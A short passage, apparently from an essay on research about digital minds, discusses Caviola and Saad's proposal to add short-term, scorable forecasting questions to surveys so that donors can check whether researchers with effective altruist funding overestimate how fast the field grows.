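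A simpler check is to compare researchers' forecasts with what happens. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys include short-term questions, such as whether rights for digital minds will become a political issue within two years. Anyone could score the answers to such questions, which nobody can yet do for predictions about when machines will become conscious. If researchers with effective altruist funding kept overestimating how quickly the subject would grow, and outsiders did not, donors would have a reason to trust the funded researchers' other estimates less.
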